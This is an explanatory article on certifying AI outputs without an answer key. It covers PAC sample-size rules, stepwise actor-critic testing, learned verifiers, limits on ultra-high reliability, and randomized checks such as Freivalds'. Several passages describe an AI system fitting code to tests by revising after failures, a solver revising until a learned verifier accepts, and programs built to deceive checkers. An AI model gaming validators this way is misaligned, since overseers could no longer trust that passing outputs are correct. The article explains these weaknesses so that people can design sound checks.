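# Verifying AI outputs without an answer key: probably-approximately-correct guarantees and their limits

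## What it means to certify an answer without an answer key

Verifying an AI output means establishing whether it is correct, usually by comparing it with a known answer. A benchmark for language models, for example, comes with an answer key, and the score is the share of the model's answers that match it. Comparison is impossible when an AI system solves a problem that no one has solved before, and impractical when it would be very expensive for people to work out the answers.

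An alternative comes from software testing and from learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be inferred from random samples. A tester runs the solution on many random inputs and checks each output with a procedure that can recognise a correct one. If every output passes, the tester infers that failures are rare. This inference gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with high confidence, the solution fails on at most a small fraction of inputs.

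Suppose an AI system writes a program that sorts lists of people by age, and nobody supplies the correctly sorted lists. Anyone can still check whether the ages in an output ever decrease from one entry to the next, and whether the output contains exactly the same people as the input. An output that passes both checks is correct, whatever method the program used.

### The parts of a check

Ground truth is a trusted correct answer to compare an output with. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of how testers decide whether a program behaved correctly, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat it as an imaginary judge that always gives the right answer, and they add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Testers can often use a specification instead, which is a precise statement of what a correct program must do, independent of any implementation. For sorting, the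 specification consists of the two properties above, that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input.

A validator, which software testers usually call an oracle, determines whether an output is correct for a given input. An input generator produces the test inputs. In *Sortacle*, a Brown University programming assignment, students write both for the task of sorting people by age, then combine them into a tester that accepts or rejects any sorting program.

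The students could compare their outputs with those of an existing correct sorting program. A program used this way is called a reference implementation, and it is often slower than the one being tested. Two correct programs can disagree when there are ties, since two people aged 30 may come in either order. In the assignment's square root example, a tester who expects 2 for the input 4 will reject −2, which is also valid. Squaring the output and checking that the result is 4 would accept either root. A reference implementation may also contain bugs, and a program that reproduces them will pass.

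A validator can therefore be unsound, meaning it accepts some wrong answers, or incomplete, meaning it rejects some correct ones. Comparison with a correct reference sorter is sound but incomplete, because it rejects correct outputs that order ties differently. A validator that checks only whether the ages are in order is complete but unsound, since it passes a program that always returns an empty list. Passing a wrong output or a faulty program is called a false acceptance. This is the more serious error for certification, because it results in bad programs being certified, while an incomplete validator rejects good ones. Either property can also hold with a stated probability. For example, a validator might accept a wrong answer with a probability of at most one in a thousand.

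The source of a validator depends on the field. *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, 2024) lists several. An experiment can provide the correct output. Some algorithmic problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Others can be checked by brute-force calculation, or by testing small cases and assuming that larger ones behave the same way. These methods differ considerably in strength, and testing small cases cannot confirm the assumption about larger ones. In *Automation and Validation*, the mathematician John D. Cook describes consistency checks, which are weaker still, such as checking that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs or that energy is conserved. A correct answer must pass these checks, but many wrong answers may pass them too.

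### One answer, one program, or a stream of answers

People who ask whether an AI output is correct may want to certify different things. Someone who has received one sorted list wants to know whether that list is correct. Someone about to install the sorting program wants to know how it will behave on future lists. Someone who relies on a language model for many separate questions wants to know how many of its answers will be wrong.

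An error rate cannot certify a single answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and receives the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90 percent on algebra benchmarks, but that score measures average performance over some distribution of questions and doesn't guarantee that 42 is correct. Cook points out that work that is right 90 percent of the time can be very valuable, provided one can find the other 10 percent.

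For the program, an error rate is the right kind of statement. The program is fixed, the inputs vary, and the error rate is the probability that the program gives a wrong output on an input from the test distribution, which is the probability distribution the test inputs come from. The stream of answers has the same mathematical form, with the whole AI system as the program and the questions as the inputs. The guarantee then limits the long-run share of wrong answers, as long as the system does not change and the questions keep coming from the same distribution, but it does not identify which answers are wrong. A design for one particular bridge is a harder case because it has no population of inputs unless someone defines one, such as the loads and winds the bridge will meet. A guarantee would then cover only the bridge's response to those inputs.

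If a validator can judge any single output, testing on a sample may seem pointless, because one could check every output as it appears. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, recommends this and works it out for sorting. Checking that a list is in order takes time proportional to its length, but checking that it contains the same items as the original is essentially as hard as sorting them again. The sorting program therefore also outputs a certificate that records each item's original position. The validator goes through the certificate once, confirming that each item matches the one in the recorded position and marking that position as used. If a position comes up twice, the certificate is invalid. This also takes linear time, and the validator is so short that its designers could prove it correct with a proof assistant, a program that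 checks formal proofs. Each list that passes the validator is therefore guaranteed to be sorted correctly.

Where such a fast check exists, it is better than any error rate. Sampling is useful when the only validator is too slow to run every time, which is usually the case when a new program is meant to be fast. Optimized GPU kernels, which are small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor, are the main test case for PAC guarantees because a slower reference implementation is usually available to validate them on sampled inputs, but running it on every call would cancel the speed gained from optimization.

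### How many tests are enough

The idea behind the guarantee comes from *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked when a machine can learn a concept from examples in a feasible number of steps. He uses the example of an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of a known number of types. A small sample can't be guaranteed to include every type, because some may be very rare. But with probability above 99 percent, a sample of moderate size will include the types that make up all but 1 percent of the marbles, however common or rare each type is. The guarantee therefore allows for a small part of the urn to go unseen, and for a small chance that the sample was unlucky and missed more than that.

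For simplicity, Valiant used a single number for both allowances, but he remarked that two would be more precise. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) separates them into an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), ε is the "approximately correct" part of the name and δ is the "probably" part. Neither can be zero, because a random sample may by bad luck consist of the same point repeated, and even a representative sample is finite and can miss fine details of the distribution.

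Testing a hypothesis is simpler than learning one, because the tester already has the hypothesis and only needs to decide whether to accept it. Angluin treats this task as well. The tester draws random examples and checks the hypothesis against each, instead of asking an expert whether it is exactly right, which the expert may be unable to tell. For the sorting program, the calculation is as follows.

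Suppose that the program's true error rate is greater than ε. Then it passes a test on one random input with probability less than 1 − ε. If the inputs are independent, it passes m tests in a row with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−εm). The tester wants that probability to be no greater than δ, and solving e^(−εm) ≤ δ for m gives

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

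With a tolerance of ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the rule requires 300 passes without a failure. (The exact expression (0.99)^m falls below 0.05 at 299.) A program that fails even one test gets no certificate. Reducing ε increases the number of tests much faster than reducing δ. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number only from 300 to 691. With δ still at 0.05, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it to about 3,000, and a tolerance of one in a million requires about three million tests.

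Software testers knew this arithmetic, and some distrusted it. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Dick Hamlet (1985) notes that 45 passing tests are enough for 90 percent confidence that a program works at least 95 percent of the time. He objects that this number seems much too low and that it depends on neither the size of the program nor the size of the input domain. It doesn't depend on them for the same reason that an opinion poll need not grow with the population of the country. The number is low because the claim is modest. It allows a program to fail on one input in twenty, which would make the program useless for most purposes.

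Hamlet also found it awkward to have two probabilities in one statement. Of the two, ε describes the program and δ describes the test. Suppose a sorter fails only on lists of exactly 19 elements. If the generator picks lengths evenly from 1 to 1,000, the sorter's error rate is 0.1 percent, and it will pass all 300 tests about 74 percent of the time. The certificate is then true even though the bug remains, because 0.1 percent is within the 1 percent tolerance. A PAC guarantee permits bugs as long as the inputs that trigger them are rare.

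The failure probability δ concerns chance in drawing the test sample. A program with an error rate above 1 percent would pass, on average, on at most 5 of every 100 such samples. This does not mean that a program that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good. If 10 of 1,000 sorting programs were perfect and the other 990 had error rates just above 1 percent, tests on 300 fresh inputs each would pass all 10 perfect programs and about 49 of the others. Most of the certificates would be false, even though the rule had worked as derived. How far a certificate can be trusted therefore depends partly on how good the programs were to begin with.

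### What the rule assumes

The derivation is short enough that one can see everything it depends on:

1. The validator is right, at least in the sense that it never passes a wrong output.
2. The test inputs are independent draws from the distribution that matters, which is normally the distribution of inputs in actual use.
3. Nobody chose or adjusted the program by looking at these tests.

A correct validator is harder to write than the sorting example suggests. Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing*, examined three years of student validators for the Brown assignment. They set aside 3 of 205 that failed even the most basic cases, and ran the other 202 against outputs that violated one property at a time. Fifty failed at least one check. Only 4 validators accepted lists in the wrong order, but 34 accepted lists whose members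 had changed, for example when a new person replaced an old one. Just one rejected a valid ordering of ties. The students were mostly in their first semester, though well prepared, and three quarters of them made no error that the checks could find. Most of the errors were false acceptances, which more tests can't fix. If a validator ignores names, a program that scrambles the names on every list will pass however many tests are run.

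The distribution of inputs is often the hardest of the three to get right. Hamlet gives the example of a program that processes radar signals. Real signals are highly structured, and inputs picked evenly from everything the program could in principle receive would almost never resemble one. Recorded signals would be a better source, as old payroll files would be for a payroll program. Deliberately strange inputs are good for finding bugs, but, as Hamlet (1990) later observed, tests designed to expose failures are not representative of daily operation, so passing them supports no estimate of the error rate in use. That rate can depend heavily on the input distribution. The sorter that fails on 19 elements, for example, is wrong every time for a club with 19 members.

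In a 1985 report, Hamlet goes further and doubts that a usage distribution always exists. Hamlet argues that a large program may consist of many special cases, written by different people under different conditions, so that good behaviour in one part is no evidence about another. This argument doesn't undermine the formula, which makes no assumption about how errors are spread through a program. If the inputs come from the usage distribution, then the special cases that the sample missed are, with high confidence, also rare in use. But the doubt about the usage distribution is justified when usage shifts from month to month, or when the program is new and has no users, because there is then no settled distribution to draw from.

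Hamlet hoped to avoid the difficulty by applying Valiant's urn argument directly, with successes and failures as the two types of marble, to obtain a probability that the program is correct. For a probability of 0.99, Valiant's bound requires about 1,320 tests. But the urn argument establishes only that any type making up at least 1 percent of the draws has probably appeared. The tests would almost certainly miss a failure on one input in a billion, and whether a type makes up 1 percent of the draws still depends on how the inputs are chosen.

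The first step of the derivation assumes that nobody fit the program to the tests. A program with an error rate above ε passes a random test with probability below 1 − ε only if the program was already fixed when the test was drawn. Hamlet asks the reader to imagine the programmer as an antagonist who knows the test methods in advance and adjusts an incorrect program to pass. In the extreme case, a "sorting program" could store the 300 test lists with their sorted versions and return nonsense for everything else. It would pass every test with an error rate close to 100 percent. An AI system that revises its code after each failed test can also fit the code to the tests, without intending to. Picking the best of many candidates on the same tests is a milder form of the problem, and a larger sample can compensate for it if the candidates were fixed beforehand. The simplest protection is to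 draw new inputs after the program is final and use them only once.

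## Theorems on testing each step of a solution

A tester can certify a finished program by running it on enough random inputs. On hard problems, an AI system usually reaches a finished program through many smaller steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. PAC-reasoning, the framework that Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues published in December 2024, applies this sampling rule to every step as the system builds the solution.

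The reason to test each step is that errors accumulate. If a solution has k steps and each goes wrong independently with probability ε, the whole solution is correct with probability (1 − ε)^k, which is about e^(−kε). With an error rate of 1 percent per step, this probability is 37 percent for 100 steps and below 1 percent for 500.

Language models follow this formula only loosely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge for a long task, so the models only had to execute it. Per-step accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, so long chains did worse than the formula predicts. Letting the models reason before they answered reduced this effect. The paper also points out that small improvements in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. By the formula, raising per-step accuracy from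 99 to 99.9 percent lengthens the chain that succeeds half the time from about 69 steps to about 693.

Other work suggests that the formula is too pessimistic. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks that also supplied the solution strategy in the prompt, found that errors cluster on a few hard steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) estimates that 5 to 10 percent of tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) depend on distant context, and gives these key tokens a separate error rate from the rest. If an answer of 10,000 tokens contains only 20 key decisions, each with a 1 percent error rate, and the other tokens are almost always right, the answer is correct about 82 percent of the time. If every token had a 1 percent error rate, a correct answer would be practically impossible. The formula is therefore best read as an illustration. The theorems of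 PAC-reasoning don't depend on it, because they assume neither a constant error rate nor independence between steps.

### Building a solution from tested parts

The framework's main components are an actor and a critic. The actor, in practice a language model, usually proposes several versions of the next step. The critic tests these proposals and discards those that fail.

In bottom-up construction, the actor and critic build a computation graph. Each vertex holds one function, which takes its inputs from the original problem or from earlier vertices, and the last vertex produces the answer. A program that ranks a running club's members might have one vertex that groups race results by member, another that averages each member's times, and a third that sorts the averages. The actor and critic finalize each function before any later function uses it.

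With each proposed function, the actor supplies an example validator, which checks that step alone. The critic draws m problem inputs from the test distribution, runs them through the existing part of the graph, and applies the new function to the resulting values. This tests the averaging function on the same kinds of grouped results that it will receive in use, and in the same proportions.

Correct steps can still produce a wrong solution, for example if the club wanted to rank its members by their best times. The framework therefore also needs a decomposition oracle, a procedure that confirms that the steps would solve the original problem if each were correct.

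### Certifying every proposal that survives

Testing many proposals on the same inputs raises the chance that a bad one gets lucky. Lemma 1 of the paper gives the number of tests that makes up for this. Let P be a finite set of proposals and |P| the number of proposals in it. If the critic tests them all on m independent inputs, where

m ≥ ln(|P|/δ) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every proposal that passes all m tests has an error rate of at most ε.

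As in the calculation for a single program, a proposal with an error rate above ε passes all m tests with probability at most e^(−εm). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The set contains at most |P| such proposals, so the probability that any of them passes all m tests is at most |P|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the lemma. The union bound doesn't require the events to be independent, so all the proposals can be tested on the same inputs.

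Because |P| appears inside a logarithm, the number of tests needed grows slowly as proposals are added. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, one proposal needs 300 tests, a hundred need 761, and ten thousand need 1,221. The lemma also applies to the earlier batch of 1,000 sorting programs, where about 49 of the 990 bad ones passed 300 tests. With 991 tests, the chance that any bad program passes them all is below 5 percent.

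### From one step to the whole solution

Theorem 1 uses the union bound a second time, now over the steps. Suppose the graph has at most k_max vertices. The critic tests each step with a tolerance of ε/(2k_max) and a failure probability of δ/k_max. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the steps then meet their tolerances, and the inputs on which any step fails have a total probability of at most ε/2. The theorem reserves the other half of ε for inputs on which the decomposition itself is wrong. Putting these values into Lemma 1 gives

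m ≥ 2 k_max ln(|P| k_max/δ) / ε.

With 100 proposals per step, at most 20 steps, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires 9,765 samples. The logarithm in the bound is ln 200,000, or about 12.2. The finished solution then fails on at most 5 percent of inputs, with 99 percent confidence.

Errors still add up along the chain, but each step has passed a test strict enough to keep the total within the limit. In this example, each step may fail on at most 0.125 percent of inputs. Longer solutions need stricter tests, and the sample size grows slightly faster than the number of steps. With 100 steps instead of 20, the sample size would be about 55,300.

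### Writing the main function first

Computation graphs are awkward for ordinary programs, as the paper illustrates with merge sort. This algorithm splits a list into one-element lists, merges them in pairs into sorted lists of two, merges those into lists of four, and continues until one list remains. The main function calls a helper, "merge", that combines two sorted lists. The code is the same for every input length, but a computation graph would need a different shape for each length. It would also need a separate vertex for every call to the helper, so the actor would have to write the same helper seven times to sort eight elements.

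Top-down construction avoids this by letting the actor write the main function first and refer to helpers that do not exist yet. Each node of the search tree records which functions have been written and which have been declared but are still missing. At the root, only the target function is missing. Each proposal writes one missing function and may declare new helpers. For merge sort, the first proposal writes the main function and declares "merge", and the next writes "merge". The program is complete when no functions are missing.

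To test the main function before its helper exists, the critic needs a stand-in. The actor must therefore supply a reference implementation of every helper. The critic runs the main function on a random list with the reference helper in place and validates the result. During the same run it records every pair of lists that the main function passes to the helper, and these pairs become the test inputs for the real "merge" once the actor has written it. The new helper counts as wrong on an original list if it gets any of the recorded calls wrong. With error defined in this way, Lemma 2 gives the same sample size as Lemma 1, and Theorem 2 certifies the complete program when

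m ≥ k_max ln(|P| k_max/δ) / ε.

With the same numbers as before, this comes to 4,883 samples. The requirement is half that of Theorem 1 because the critic has already checked that the main function works when its helpers do, so no part of ε has to cover a faulty decomposition.

The merge-sort program printed in the paper is a useful test case because it has a bug. Its main loop stops one element too early, so when the length of a list is one more than a power of two (2, 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on), the last element never gets merged in. For example, [2, 1] comes back unchanged. Because the helper is correct, a stepwise test would place the fault in the main function.

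The chance of finding the bug depends on how the tester chooses the lists. Suppose all the ages in a list differ and come in random order. If the tester picks lengths uniformly at random from 1 to 1,000, the program is wrong on about 0.9 percent of lists, and 4,883 tests are almost certain to expose the bug. If the tester picks lengths uniformly at random from 1 to a million, the error rate falls to about 0.002 percent, and the program passes all 4,883 tests about 91 percent of the time.

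### Why test the steps at all

Top-down construction requires a validator for the final answer, because the main function needs one like every other function. A tester with that validator could ignore the steps and test only the finished program on fresh inputs. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this takes 93 tests, while testing each step takes 4,883, so stepwise testing is an inefficient way to certify a program that already exists.

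The advantage of testing each step is in finding the program. Suppose a generator gets each step right half the time and the problem takes 20 steps. About one complete attempt in a million succeeds. With a reliable check after each step, the generator needs two tries per step on average, or about 40 in all. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. A generator that produces a correct next step with probability at least α may complete L steps correctly with a probability of only α^L, but a verifier that filters the steps can turn it into one that is usually right. The result also covers a group of specialist generators, such as one good at calculus and another good at induction, as long as at least one of them has a reasonable chance of getting each step right.

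This result requires that, from every correct partial solution the generators reach, at least one generator has a fair chance of continuing correctly. A valid step can still make no progress toward a solution, so Balcan and colleagues note that the condition suits settings where the checker assesses progress as well as logic. For example, a validator that checks only whether a helper function matches its description will accept a correct function that the program doesn't need.

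Stepwise testing is also useful when the individual steps can be checked but the final answer cannot. Theorem 1 covers this case, but it relies on the decomposition oracle.

### Where the validators come from

The theorems assume that validators are available, along with a decomposition oracle or reference implementations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that how to build a reference implementation depends on the domain. For algorithmic problems, it often means writing a brute-force version, which they think language models do fairly well. They acknowledge that the framework is hard to extend to diverse or poorly understood fields because it needs domain-specific validators and decomposition oracles. It is better suited to optimized GPU code, and the company doubleAI, which Shashua co-founded, lists PAC reasoning among the methods behind its system for writing such code.

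In the framework, the actor supplies both the function and its validator, so a single misunderstanding can corrupt both. If a language model misinterprets "merge" to include dropping duplicates, it may write a helper that drops them and a validator that accepts the result. If the validator at each step passes wrong outputs on a share β of inputs, the limit on the error rate of a k-step solution rises from ε to as much as ε + kβ, and more tests don't reduce the kβ term. With 20 steps and β = 0.5 percent, a limit of 5 percent rises to as much as 15 percent.

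One might instead learn a verifier from expert-labelled examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach for solutions written in ordinary language. The learner receives solutions in which an expert has marked the first faulty step, and picks any verifier from a finite class H that agrees with all the labels. If H contains a perfect verifier, the union bound gives the same formula as Lemma 1, with |H| in place of |P|. For a million candidate verifiers, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 1,682 labelled solutions.

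That guarantee fails when a solver uses the verifier's feedback to revise its work, which is when people most want a validator. A solver that learns that step 7 is faulty will replace it and try again until the verifier accepts. Balcan and colleagues explain that the accepted solution then has no guarantee, because the solver has queried the verifier many times and its revised solutions no longer come from the distribution the verifier learned from. An exact validator, such as a check that a list is in order, does not have this weakness because it is right about every output, however the solver arrived at it.

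A stricter goal is a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty solution. Balcan and colleagues show that this takes no more training problems than before if each problem has only a few correct solutions, the learner receives all of them, and the number of possible steps is finite. If a problem has many correct solutions and the learner receives just one at random, the required sample can grow in proportion to |H|, so a million candidates can require about a million examples instead of a few thousand.

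Even when an expert corrects the verifier after every decision, learning to avoid all false acceptances may require rejecting a lot of correct work. Balcan and colleagues (2026) construct a class H of verifiers for which any learner that never accepts a wrong step may have to make |H| − 1 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct work. If the learner may accept a single wrong step, it can learn the same class with only one mistake in total. They argue that rejecting correct work often does less harm than accepting an error, since the solver can try again after a rejection, whereas later steps build on an accepted error. But if a single false acceptance would be a disaster, learning the verifier may take too many corrections to be practical.

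### Proposals that depend on the sample

Lemma 1 also requires the set P to exist before anyone draws the sample. In the theorems, however, the critic uses the same sample of m inputs for every step, and the actor writes its proposals for the second step after learning which proposals passed the first. The later proposals can therefore depend on the sample, so the lemma does not cover them.

The simplest remedy is to draw m new inputs for every step. The lemma then applies at each step, and the total rises by a factor of k_max, to 195,300 samples under Theorem 1 and 97,660 under Theorem 2. The larger total requires just over three minutes of computing per proposal if running and validating a step takes a millisecond, but about 22 years if it takes an hour of simulation.

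Real searches also backtrack. The actor may abandon a branch or submit several rounds of proposals for the same function, and each round gives a bad proposal another chance to pass by luck. The failure probability δ must therefore cover every round of the search, including those on abandoned branches. With 1,000 rounds instead of 20, the example for Theorem 2 needs 6,448 new inputs per round, or about 6.4 million in total. Methods for reusing a sample can reduce this number, but they require separate mathematical analysis.

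Theorem 2 has another condition, which matters when a helper has more than one acceptable output. For example, a delivery program might have one helper that finds a shortest route and another that estimates the fuel for it. If the actor writes the fuel estimator first, the critic tests it on routes from the reference route-finder. The finished route-finder may break ties differently, and the estimator then receives routes it was never tested on. The theorem's conclusion is safe when each helper has exactly one correct output for each input. Otherwise, the tester should also run the finished program on fresh inputs, which takes comparatively little effort.

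### Failures too rare to sample

The sample size is inversely proportional to ε, so sampling becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion with 95 percent confidence takes about three billion tests without a failure. For the 20-step example, Theorem 2 would require about 244 billion tests at that tolerance.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA study by Butler and Finelli, describes this problem in life-critical software. Their example is a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy in real time would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114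 years.

Such strict requirements can be reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems in civil aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure from any one critical system, and each aircraft has many of them.

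Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer should believe after a program has run without failure. They use Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them on the evidence. If the observer starts with no knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for a further t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore 1 in 2, and the chance of another ten thousand is only 1 in 11. To become confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, the observer must have been nearly that confident beforehand. That prior confidence needs its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found that a good record with similar products or methods supports only modest claims.

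Engineers have tried to get around the problem by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. Each fix lowers the failure rate, so they fit a curve to the data to predict when the rate will be low enough. When Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, the curve for one program implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

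Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, then two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that three particular versions fail independently would require testing for joint failures as rare as the target failure rate, which is the original problem.

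Stepwise testing is subject to the same limit because the union bound adds the failure probabilities, and a sum of probabilities is never smaller than its largest term. The union bound holds however the failures are related. Multiplying the probabilities could give a much smaller result, but that requires the failures to be independent.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to their standard would take about 1.3 years. They expected few real-time systems to qualify, but with today's computing power many ordinary functions do. At a millisecond per test, three billion tests take about 35 days on one processor, or 50 minutes on a thousand. A flight control system that reads ten inputs per second is still impractical to test this way. To meet the one-in-a-billion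 limit for a 10-hour mission, it may fail on only about 3 inputs in 10^15, and testing for that would take the same thousand processors about 34 years.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They expect doubt to shift to the equipment, especially to whether the validator is completely trustworthy. They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000, because what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

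Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, even though another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

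### Inputs that change after testing

A PAC guarantee applies to the test distribution, but users may supply different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another. However, a simple bound carries over if one knows how far the two distributions can differ.

Suppose no input is more than C times as likely in use as in testing. If the inputs on which the program fails have a total probability of at most ε in testing, their total probability in use is at most Cε. To keep the failure probability in use to at most ε, the tester must test to a tolerance of ε/C, which takes C times as many tests.

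The faulty merge sort illustrates the bound. The tester picks list lengths uniformly from 1 to 1,000, and the program fails on about 0.9 percent of the lists. A club then uses it for lists whose lengths vary uniformly from 1 to 100. Each of these lengths is ten times as likely as in testing, so C is 10, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 9 percent. The actual rate is about 5.8 percent. If all the club's lists have three members, C is 1,000 and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100 percent. The program gets two-thirds of these lists wrong.

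C can be large even when each change looks small. If an input has ten independent features, and one value of each feature is twice as likely in use as in testing, then the combination of those ten values is 1,024 times as likely. Testing cannot determine C, because C depends on what users will do. Someone has to supply a value from knowledge of the application, or restrict the program to inputs for which that value holds.

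If an input can occur in use but had no chance of occurring in testing, no value of C is large enough, so there is no bound. For example, a test that stops at lists of 1,000 people never includes a list of 1,025. The faulty merge sort gets more than 99.9 percent of lists of that length wrong, even though a certificate that it fails on at most 1 percent of the tested lengths would be true.

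## Randomized checks and interactive proofs that hold against any wrong answer

A PAC guarantee depends on the test distribution because its randomness comes from the choice of inputs. Some problems allow a stronger guarantee, in which the input stays fixed and the checker makes random choices when it examines the output. This guarantee applies to the user's exact input and limits the chance of accepting any wrong answer, whether it comes from a bug or from a program designed to deceive the checker.

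### Checking a matrix product

The standard example is a check for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications of individual numbers. Freivalds' check only multiplies matrices by vectors (single columns of numbers), which takes n² multiplications each.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Suppose a program returns a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51) as their product. The last entry is wrong, since it should be 50, but the checker doesn't know this. It proceeds as follows:

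1. Flip a coin for each entry of a vector r to make it 0 or 1. Suppose the result is r = (0, 1).
2. Multiply B by r, which gives (6, 8), and then multiply A by that result, which gives (22, 50).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives (22, 51).
4. Compare the two results, and reject C if they differ, as they do here.

If AB = C, then A(Br) always equals Cr, so the check never rejects a correct product, though it can accept a wrong one by chance. In this example, r = (1, 1) also exposes the error, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) multiply the faulty column by zero, so the check misses the error half the time.

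The check catches any wrong C with probability at least 1/2. Let D = AB − C, so the two results, A(Br) and Cr, differ by Dr. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row and some column j. In that row, Dr equals d times the jth entry of r, plus terms that depend only on the other entries of r. With those other entries fixed, changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two values can make the total zero. Because the jth entry is set by a fair coin flip, the total is zero with probability at most 1/2. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 2^20, which is less than one in a million.

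Each round takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for recomputing the product by the schoolbook method. Below n = 60, recomputing takes fewer multiplications. If each entry of r is instead a random integer from 0 to 999, at most one of the thousand values can let the error go undetected, so two rounds give the same one-in-a-million limit. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* presents the check alongside Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices in about n^2.81 steps, because efficient code tends to be complex and complex code tends to have bugs.

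The random vector must be unpredictable. If a program could predict that the checker would use r = (1, 1), it could return (44, 49) as the second row instead of (43, 50), and the two errors would cancel. If the checker draws new random vectors for every answer, a program gains little from trying again. Even if it submits a thousand wrong products, the chance that any of them passes 20 rounds is below 0.1 percent, by the union bound, and ten more rounds reduce it to below one in a million. A verifier learned from labelled examples has no such protection against a solver that keeps revising its work.

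The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but GPUs usually round their results, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is as accurate as can be expected. The checker therefore needs a tolerance, and errors below it can pass.

### Program checkers

Freivalds' check is an example of a program checker. Manuel Blum proposed this idea in the 1980s, and Blum and Kannan developed it in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). A checker receives a program P, an input I and a number k that sets the confidence level. It can run P on I and on other inputs, but it can't look inside P. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's original definition, which has two conditions for every program that always halts:

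- If P is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- If P is wrong on I, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

If P is right on I but wrong on some other input, the definition permits either verdict. A verdict of "buggy" therefore means that P probably has a bug somewhere, while a verdict of "correct" is evidence only that P's output on I is right.

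Every computable problem has a trivial checker, which solves the problem again with a correct program and compares the answers. To rule this out, Kompella and Adleman require a useful checker to run much faster than any program for the problem, not counting the time P, the program being checked, takes to answer the checker's calls.

Their own checker is for modular exponentiation, the main operation in RSA encryption, in which the program computes the remainder of a^b after division by m. The checker uses the rule that a^b times a^f equals a^(b+f). Suppose the program returns 4 for 3^5 modulo 7, when the correct answer is 5. The checker picks a random exponent, say f = 2, and runs the program on 3^2 and 3^7. The program correctly returns 2 and 3. Since 4 × 2 leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 3, the checker has found an inconsistency.

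This works only if the program is right about most other exponents, so the checker first tests the program on random ones. Computing large powers itself would take too much computation, so it begins with exponents small enough to check directly, then moves to exponents with twice as many bits, using the program's earlier answers to check the new ones. About eleven doublings cover a 2,048-bit exponent. The method turns a low error rate on random inputs, the same kind of evidence a PAC test provides, into a guarantee for one chosen input, because a simple equation connects the answer on that input to answers on random ones.

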